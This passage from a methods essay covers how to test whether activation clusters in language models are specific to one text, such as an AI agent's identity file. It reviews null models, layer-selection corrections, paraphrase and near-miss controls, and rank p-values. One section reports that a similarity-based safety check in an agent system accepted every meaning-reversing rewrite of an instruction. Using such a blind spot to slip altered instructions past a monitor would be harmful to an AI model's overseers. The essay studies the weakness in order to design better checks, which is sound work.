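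*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, January 2025) gives a clear example of this using sparse autoencoders, networks that break hidden states down into components. Researchers often judge these components automatically. One language model describes the text that activates a component, and a model then uses the description to tell correctly marked examples from incorrectly marked ones. Random guessing would score 0.5.

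Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. The gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so a repeated word had a different vector each time. The control's components scored near chance. The score therefore depended on words having consistent vectors and hardly at all on training.

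Trained and random models did differ in how many different tokens activated a component. In trained models, this variety increased with depth, while in random ones the components mostly responded to one token or a few. A description such as "activates on the word *Tuesday*" is easy to write and check, so an untrained network can score well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a similar test to the autoencoder itself by leaving part of it at random values. When the researchers used five components at a time to predict labels, these partly random autoencoders scored only 3 to 8 per cent below fully trained ones.

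There is also evidence that training creates clusters. *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering* (2024) follows a model through training and reports that its hidden states increasingly clustered by task, especially in the higher layers, although the model never saw the task labels. The grouping in the word vectors, before the first layer, hardly changed. This comparison is a better control than a single untrained copy because it separates what the layers learned from what was already present in the words. The same comparison for Vasilenko's 15 files would show how much of the gap between YAR and the other agents depends on shared words. If Llama with random layers already placed YAR's versions three times closer to one another than to the other files, training would have contributed little to the cluster.

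### Nobody seems to have measured tightness on scrambled text

Scrambling the words of a text keeps its vocabulary and length but destroys its sentences. Several studies have compared original and scrambled texts, but none measures whether scrambling loosens a cluster of related texts, so the evidence is indirect.

The closest is Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*. They measured how far 16 models agree about which sentences are similar. For each model, they computed the distances between all pairs of sentences, and then they correlated the rankings of those distances between models. When both models read the same 750 normal sentences, the correlation was 0.47. They then gave one of the two models an altered version:

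| Version read by one model | Agreement with the other model |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 |
| Paraphrase | 0.44 |
| Same words, scrambled | 0.22 |
| Content words only, shuffled | 0.21 |

Paraphrases preserved the pattern of distances much better than scrambled sentences did, so these models represent more than vocabulary. In the first layer, however, scrambled sentences matched about as well as the originals and better than paraphrases. The effect of word order grew through the middle of the networks. A cluster at an early layer is therefore more likely to reflect shared words.

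Wu and Khosla's other tests suggest caution about the middle layers too. Swapping who did what, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", barely reduced the agreement between the two models. Adding or removing a negation cut it from 0.43 to 0.18. When both models read the same lists of invented words, they still agreed at 0.31, so some of the geometry that models share can't come from meaning.

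*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) shuffled the sentences within whole documents, which doesn't change how often each word appears, and found that hidden states could still separate shuffled documents from intact ones. The separation grew with more shuffling. However, the paper read the hidden states after a prompt about coherence, which may have led the model to represent it. Averaging the hidden states of a document without that prompt might give a weaker result.

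Two more studies measured how shuffling text affects intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies locally, and got opposite results. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found a peak in the middle layers that was much lower for shuffled text. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, found that shuffling made the peak higher. Cheng and colleagues used the last tokens of many 20-token sequences, while Viswanathan and colleagues used all the tokens of one 1,024-token prompt. So shuffling lowers the intrinsic dimension across separate texts but raises it across the tokens within one text.

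Neither result measures how tight the clusters are. Both studies estimated the dimension from ratios of distances, such as the distance from a point to its fourth-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its second-nearest. These ratios would be the same if every distance in a cluster were ten times smaller.

### Correcting for the choice of layer

Chytas and Singh chose the layer with the clearest clusters, so a shuffled-label test has to account for that choice. The most developed method for doing this comes from a debate about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the 2024 proposal that models converge on similar representations as they become more capable, even when one processes text and another processes images.

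Gröger and colleagues tested the proposal on 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using 1,024 images with matching text. They found two sources of false agreement. One is the length of the hidden states. Take two sets of $n$ random vectors with $d$ coordinates each, which have nothing to do with each other. Their expected score on linear CKA, a common measure of similarity between models, is about

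$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

This follows from the paper's result that the overlap between two unrelated sets grows with their dimensions instead of averaging zero. With eight coordinates per sample, a ratio Gröger and colleagues used in their tests on random data, pure noise would score 0.89. Real hidden states vary mostly in fewer directions, so their baseline is lower. Neighbour-based measures don't have this problem. If each item has ten nearest neighbours among 1,023 others, two unrelated models share about 1 per cent of them by chance.

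The other source is the choice of layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers, and deeper models have more, so the best match is high even for noise.

Gröger and colleagues removed both effects by shuffling which image goes with which text. Before the correction, the similarity score's correlation with the language model's ability was 0.86 for linear CKA and 0.89 for Procrustes distance, another global measure. After it, those correlations fell to 0.45 and 0.39, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, not on the overall arrangement.

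You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, used the same correction in September 2026. Applied to concept clusters, it would work like this:

1. Compute the separation at every layer with the real labels and keep the highest value.
2. Shuffle the labels once, and use that same shuffle at every layer.
3. Compute the separation at every layer again and keep the highest value, whichever layer it comes from.
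4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times, and compare the real highest value with the shuffled ones.

Here is an example with invented numbers, three layers and only four shuffles.

| | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.10 | 0.12 | **0.18** | **0.18** |
| Shuffle 1 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Shuffle 2 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Shuffle 3 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
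| Shuffle 4 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

If a researcher picks layer 24 and looks only at that column, none of the four shuffles reaches 0.18, so the p-value is 1/5, the lowest possible with four shuffles. But two of the shuffles reach 0.18 at some other layer, and the researcher would have picked that layer instead, so the corrected p-value is 3/5. With 500 shuffles, as You and colleagues used, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.002.

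The shuffle has to be the same at every layer because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so a lucky shuffle at layer 20 is usually lucky at layer 21 too. Shuffling each layer separately would create more independent chances of a lucky result than there really are, which would make the test too strict. Layers with a small common offset would dominate the last column because their cosine distances are larger. Dividing each layer's scores by their spread across the shuffles would make the layers comparable.

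A label-shuffling test can overstate the evidence for a direction if the direction isn't rebuilt after each shuffle. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) describes a direction in hidden states that orders 75 social roles from small-scale to large-scale. The researchers found strong evidence for the ordering when they shuffled the roles' labels but kept the direction fixed. The evidence was weaker when they rebuilt the direction from the shuffled labels each time. The two largest-scale levels weren't significantly different from each other in any of the tests.

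In You and colleagues' study, the agreement between models stayed significant after the correction for all 204 pairs, both for shared neighbours and for a measure of how the whole set of items connects. But the agreement shrank once they also required the distances to match, even after putting each model's distances on a common scale. At successively stricter settings, the neighbour score kept 86, 39 and 6 per cent of its value. If this also holds between language models, one model is a fair guide to which texts are neighbours in another, but not to how tightly they cluster there.

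### Any coherent document could pass

The four null models change the labels, the groups, the network or the word order, but none of them puts a different document in the cluster. Seven careful paraphrases of a coffee machine's manual, compared with other manuals, would probably pass all four tests. They would be closer together than shuffled or random groups, and training would probably bring them closer than their shared words alone. A p-value of 0.002 against each null model would show that YAR's cluster is real and that training helped to produce it, but Sigma's cluster could probably have the same p-values.

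## How can one test whether a cluster belongs to one text or concept alone?

The most direct test is to measure many other documents in the same way and see whether the target stands out. Vasilenko tested one paraphrased control, Sigma, but a single control can't show what is usual. The protocol below uses many controls and adds texts that differ from the target in only one respect. Its running example is a file that defines an AI agent. For a concept such as Narnia, prompts about the concept would replace the paraphrases.

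### Decide what the cluster should show

People who call a cluster a fingerprint could mean that the versions of a file are unusually close together, that a new paraphrase can be recognised as a version of that file, or that texts with a different meaning fall outside the cluster's region. Any of these claims can be true when the others are false, so a researcher should choose which claim to test before collecting data.

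The claim also needs a defined population of comparable texts. "Russian identity files for AI agents, with 1,400 to 1,900 tokens" is a usable definition, because someone else could collect more files that fit it. The controls should be a random sample of that population. Vasilenko instead chose control agents whose identities were far from YAR's, such as a financial analyst and a fitness coach. That makes separation easier to find, because a random sample might have included other agents with long-term memory.

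The result can depend on which other texts are used for comparison. Prompts about Narnia might be easy to tell from prompts about other famous films and novels, but hard to tell from prompts about other British children's fantasy. Both results would be correct, so the conclusion has to name the comparison texts.

### Paraphrase every control

A cluster's tightness depends partly on how freely the writer paraphrased the text. Each control text therefore needs as many paraphrases as the target, from the same writer and under the same instructions. Ideally, the writer shouldn't know which text is the target.

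Fifty controls with seven paraphrases each make 350 texts, which is a lot to write by hand, but a language model can write them. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, used a small Mistral model to write a faithful rewrite and a subtly altered copy of each of more than 83,000 short passages. If the same model rewrites every document, any style its paraphrases share should affect the target and the controls about equally.

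Adeola asked for rewrites between 1.5 and 5 times as long as the original, or 3.25 times on average, and got rewrites nearly five times as long. Length affects distances between averaged hidden states, so a protocol like this one should ask for paraphrases of equal length and discard any that are not.

The test would take little computing time. Vasilenko's main run on Llama took about 87 seconds for 16 texts, so eight versions each of 51 files would take less than 40 minutes at that rate.

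### Add near misses

A near miss is a text that resembles the target but shouldn't count as a version of it. Vasilenko's strictest controls were one kind of near miss. They kept YAR's headings and JSON fields but described an accountant, a teacher or a fitness coach, to test whether the cluster belongs to the template.

A harder test is to change one decisive fact in the text and nothing else. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists ways to do this, such as swapping who did what to whom, adding a negation, or moving an adjective to a different noun. If the altered text stays inside the cluster, being in the cluster can't show that a text contains the original fact.

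Text-comparison software often fails this test. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a safety check in a working AI agent system. The check uses a model trained for text comparison to turn an instruction and its rewritten version into vectors, and accepts the rewrite if their cosine similarity is at least 0.60. It accepted all 56 edits that changed the meaning, including one that replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" and had a cosine similarity of 0.9608.

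However, Frias found that a badly designed test can make the vectors look worse than they are. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but change most of the words when they restate it faithfully. In a test set with this pattern, every reversal scored higher than every faithful restatement in 13 of 18 experiments, the opposite of the correct ranking. After Frias balanced the amount of shared wording between faithful and altered texts, the chance that a faithful text scored higher than an altered one was between 44 and 81.5 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

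The remedy is to write all four combinations. For an invented line in an agent's file, "Ask the user before deleting a record", they could be:

| | Small edit | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule | "Ask the user before you delete a record" | "Get consent first if you want to erase an entry" |
| Different rule | "Ask the user after deleting a record" | "Erase whatever entries you like and mention it later" |

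Comparing distances within a column holds the amount of rewording roughly constant, so any difference is more likely to come from the rule. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) describes a similar precaution for small edits, comparing the effect of inserting "not" into a sentence with that of inserting the same number of harmless tokens.

### Why a long file hides a changed fact

Mean pooling makes the single-fact test especially hard for long documents. Use the earlier simplified model, where each token's hidden state is a shared vector $m$ plus an independent deviation with average squared length $s^2$. If a rewrite replaces all $T$ tokens, its distance from the original is about $s^2/(T\|m\|^2)$. If a near miss replaces only $k$ tokens, the two averages differ by $k$ terms instead of $T$, and

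$$D_{\text{near miss}} \approx \frac{k\,s^2}{T^2\|m\|^2} = \frac{k}{T}\,D_{\text{rewrite}}$$

Replacing one token in a ten-token sentence moves the sentence's average activation a tenth as far as a full rewrite does. In a 1,600-token file, the ratio is 1/1,600. Real ratios should be larger, because attention carries the change to later tokens and a faithful rewrite shares meaning with the original. But we should still expect one changed fact to barely move a long file's average, even when the model would act on that fact.

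Some of the disagreement between experiments may come from how much of the text was changed. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) compared hidden states for single questions and found that reworded questions were closer to the original than similarly worded questions about a different person. Adeola's passages averaged 116 words, and a changed name is a much smaller part of such a passage than of one question. A small model trained for text comparison placed the altered copy closer to the original than it placed the faithful rewrite in 99.58 per cent of 8,327 cases. The length of the rewrites also contributed, since the altered copies had a bigger advantage when the rewrite was longer, but the advantage was still 0.119 in average cosine in the quarter with the shortest rewrites.

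Adeola's model reads the last token, which was supposed to avoid diluting small changes, so dilution by averaging isn't the only cause.

The result also depends on the layer. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained for text comparison. They compared each text with a paraphrase and with a distractor that shared much of its wording but had a different meaning. A layer succeeded if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Averaging activations across tokens generally worked better than using the last token's. In the ordinary language models, success dipped 40 to 60 per cent of the way through the network and improved only in the later layers. Layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, which both Vasilenko and Chytas and Singh used, is halfway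 through, so a test of distinctiveness there probably needs such distractors more than a test near the end does.

### Choose the settings on other documents

Chytas and Singh chose their layer using the same prompts they used to show the clusters. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this mistake circular analysis, or "double dipping". Researchers should choose the layer, pooling method and distance threshold on a separate tuning set, then keep them fixed.

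The tuning set should contain different documents, not just different paraphrases of the test documents. Otherwise, the settings could suit those documents in particular. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about brain recordings in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*. Their method holds out both people and experimental conditions to avoid overfitting to either.

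It also helps if someone else writes the test documents. Frias tried to repair the safety check with a rule that accounted for shared wording. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on faithful and altered texts) was 0.750 on one set of test texts but 0.533, close to guessing, on a second set from a separate writing session. The good result didn't carry over because the relation between wording and meaning differed between the two sets.

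### Rank the target's tightness

A file's tightness is the average of the 28 distances among its eight versions. Those distances aren't independent, so the average counts as one observation. A study with 51 files therefore has 51 observations, not 1,428.

The researcher then counts how many controls are at least as tight as the target and computes a p-value of the same form as the one for random groups:

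$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of tighter controls}}{1 + \text{number of controls}}$$

If the target is an ordinary member of the population, it is equally likely to take any of the $n + 1$ ranks for tightness. It is therefore among the $k$ tightest documents with probability $k/(n+1)$, which is the p-value for rank $k$. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that many genetics papers leave the observed result out of both counts and so report p-values that are too small.

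With a single control document, the p-value is 1/2 if the target forms a tighter cluster and 1 if it forms a looser one, however large the difference in tightness. Testing the same two documents at more layers or in more models doesn't bring the p-value below 1/2.

| Controls | Lowest possible p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.125 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.02 |
| 99 | 0.01 |

So Vasilenko could have paraphrased all seven control agents and still not reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

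Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out a limit of this test. The p-value is valid on average over all the control sets a researcher might have drawn, but not necessarily for the particular set used. Suppose a researcher has 19 controls and calls a document unusual if it is tighter than all of them. On average, this wrongly flags 5 per cent of ordinary documents, but for the loosest tenth of control sets the rate is above 11 per cent. With 99 controls and the same 0.05 threshold, the corresponding figure is about 8 per cent.

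The problem matters more if someone tests many targets against one control set, since a control set that is unrepresentative by chance skews all the p-values. Bates and colleagues show that combining these p-values with a standard method that assumes independence can raise the false alarm rate from 5 to 20.5 per cent when there are three targets for every control.

### Identify held-out paraphrases

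A tight cluster could still overlap with another document's, so the protocol also needs to measure separation. For each document, the researcher computes a centroid from some of the versions and holds out the rest. The researcher then assigns each held-out version to the nearest centroid, and the score is the share assigned to the correct document. With 51 documents, random guessing would be right about 2 per cent of the time.

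Paraphrases need to be held out of their group's average when they are tested, because each text pulls that average towards itself. Subtracting the mean activation of a separate set of texts first would keep the offset that all activations share from hiding differences between groups. Repeating the measurement in an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the score comes from shared words. Names are probably the largest part of that effect, so the researcher should also compute the score with all names replaced by neutral placeholders.

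A nearest-centroid rule always picks some document, even for a text that belongs to none of them, so it needs a distance threshold beyond which it rejects a text. *DistDNA* (2026) describes a test with such a threshold for a related task, identifying which language model wrote a text. Its final test uses 30 models held out from the design of the rejection rule, and it counts both unknown models that the rule wrongly accepts and known models that it wrongly rejects.

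### Count the near misses that get in

The last measure is the near-miss acceptance rate, the share of near misses within the threshold distance of the target's centroid. It means little without the share of genuine paraphrases that the same threshold accepts, because a tiny threshold would reject every near miss but also nearly every paraphrase. The check that Frias examined had the opposite fault, since it accepted all 15 faithful rewrites but also the 56 altered ones.

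One reasonable threshold is the one that accepts 95 per cent of held-out paraphrases in the tuning set. The researcher should report the acceptance rate separately for template copies and fact-changed copies, and for small edits and full rewrites, because a single average could hide a complete failure on one group.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to know whether an agent's identity file has a distinctive cluster, and whether that cluster depends on a rule that the agent must ask before deleting a user's records. They sample 50 comparable files as controls and 20 more for tuning, and a language model writes seven paraphrases of each.

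On the tuning files, mean pooling at layer 20 identifies the most held-out paraphrases, and a threshold of 0.004 accepts 95 per cent of them. The researcher fixes these settings, then computes each test document's centroid from five versions and holds out three others. They also write ten copies of the target, changed so that the agent may delete records without asking. Five are small edits of the original, and five are edited paraphrases.

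| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Controls tighter than the target | 11 of 50, so p = 12/51 = 0.24 |
| Held-out paraphrases identified | 153 of 153 |
| Template copies with other content accepted | 0 of 10 |
| Copies with the changed rule accepted | 7 of 10 |

The target's cluster is the twelfth tightest of 51, which is ordinary. Every held-out paraphrase is nearest its own file's centroid, so the files are well separated. Both results can hold because tightness depends only on the scatter among one file's versions, while identification also depends on how far away the other files are.

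Most files with the opposite rule about deletion also fall inside the region, so the region isn't specific to the rule. With only ten copies, the true acceptance rate for such files could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent, but even 35 per cent would be too high for a check that someone relied on. The cluster identifies this file among the 51, but the researcher can't use it to verify that the file still contains the rule.

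If no control had been tighter than the file's cluster, the p-value would have been 1/51, and the cluster would have been unusually tight for its population. The seven altered copies would still have been inside it, so the conclusion about the rule would be the same.

### A published test on mathematical reasoning

*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) is a study with several of these features. It tests whether a model's internal activity while solving mathematics problems groups by topic, such as geometry, or by approach, such as checking every case. The study used eight open-weight models and problems from five sources, for 40 model-source combinations, with 3,800 problems per model.

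Each model first wrote a solution. The researchers then ran the problem and solution through the model again and recorded the average size of each component's activations and a measure of how strongly its weights affected the model's prediction of its own solution. The second measure uses gradients, which describe how the prediction error responds to a small change in the weights. An algorithm then clustered these measurements without seeing the topics.

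Unlike hidden states, these summaries describe how active each component is but not the direction of its vector, so two solutions could have the same summary and very different hidden states. The study is useful here mainly as an example of how to test clusters, and its findings don't carry over directly to concept attractors.

The researchers compared each combination's clusters with 200 random groupings of the same sizes. The clusters were better separated than the random groupings every time, so p was 1/201 for all 40 combinations. This comparison is the weakest part of the evidence, because an algorithm that groups nearby points will produce better-separated groups than random assignment even when the data has no real clusters. The average silhouette score, which measures separation and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.204.

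The next test is much closer to the comparison with control documents. For each of the 225 clusters, two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, read the five solutions nearest the centroid and tried to name a specific approach. A cluster counted as coherent if at least four of the five solutions followed that approach and the label did more than repeat the topic. As controls, the two models also read 80 sets of five solutions from the same source but from other clusters.

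| Judge | Real clusters judged coherent | Control sets judged coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 11.2% |

The control sets show that the judges don't find an approach in just any five solutions. But the real sets contain neighbours, while the control sets are drawn at random, so the test doesn't show that the cluster boundaries matter. Five neighbours of an arbitrary solution might be just as coherent as the real sets, so they would be a better control, just as paraphrases of another document are a better control than unrelated documents.

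Goudarzi and colleagues also checked whether the words of the solutions could explain the clusters. When they applied the same algorithm to word frequencies, one topic dominated 81.8 per cent of the resulting clusters, compared with 36.9 per cent of the clusters based on activity. So the activity summaries contain something that simple word counts don't. A study of identity files would also need this kind of evidence.

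### Did changing the approach move the cluster?

The researchers then wrote two paraphrases of each of 50 problems, plus prompts that asked for different valid approaches, similar to the protocol's pairing of paraphrases and near misses. If the clusters follow the approach, a paraphrase should stay in the original problem's cluster and a change of approach should lead to a different one.

In seven of the eight models, between 70 and 84 per cent of paraphrases stayed in the original cluster. In Mistral 7B, 48 per cent did. The shift rate for changes of approach was between 60 and 96 per cent. The researchers had set minimums in advance of 70 per cent for paraphrases and 50 per cent for shifts, and seven models met both.

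However, the two rates aren't directly comparable. The paraphrase rate counts individual prompts that stay in the original cluster, while the shift rate counts problems whose approach prompts fall in two or more clusters. A problem therefore counts as shifted even if only one of its prompts falls in a different cluster from the rest.

For Qwen2.5 1.5B, most of the reported shift rate of 0.64 could occur even if asking for a different approach had no more effect than rewording the question. Paraphrases stayed in the original cluster 72 per cent of the time, and there were 2.6 approach prompts per problem on average. If approach prompts left the cluster as often as paraphrases did, and independently of one another, three prompts would all stay with probability 0.72³ = 0.37, so the problem would count as shifted about 60 per cent of the time. With two prompts, it would count as shifted between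 40 and 48 per cent of the time.

For Ministral 8B, the same calculation gives about 45 per cent with three prompts, but the reported rate was 94 per cent, so the change of approach clearly mattered for that model. A fairer comparison for all the models would use one measure for both kinds of prompt, such as the share that leave the original problem's cluster.

### Matched controls for clusters of sentences

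Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used a different kind of control. They had gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small grid, averaged the layer 15 hidden states of each sentence of its reasoning, and sorted the sentences into 12 clusters to see which clusters appeared when the model settled on a move.

Sentences late in a piece of reasoning differ from early ones regardless of what the model has decided, so the researchers compared each deciding sentence with one at a matched position. One cluster contained 14.0 per cent of the deciding sentences and 5.9 per cent of the matched ones. This difference of 8.1 percentage points was the largest among the 12 clusters, so singling it out exaggerates the gap somewhat, but the next largest was only 3.2 points.

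They also tested whether the clusters matched labels for what each sentence was doing, such as reading the grid or working out a move. The agreement was 0.131 on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match), so they numbered the clusters in their analysis instead of naming them after concepts.
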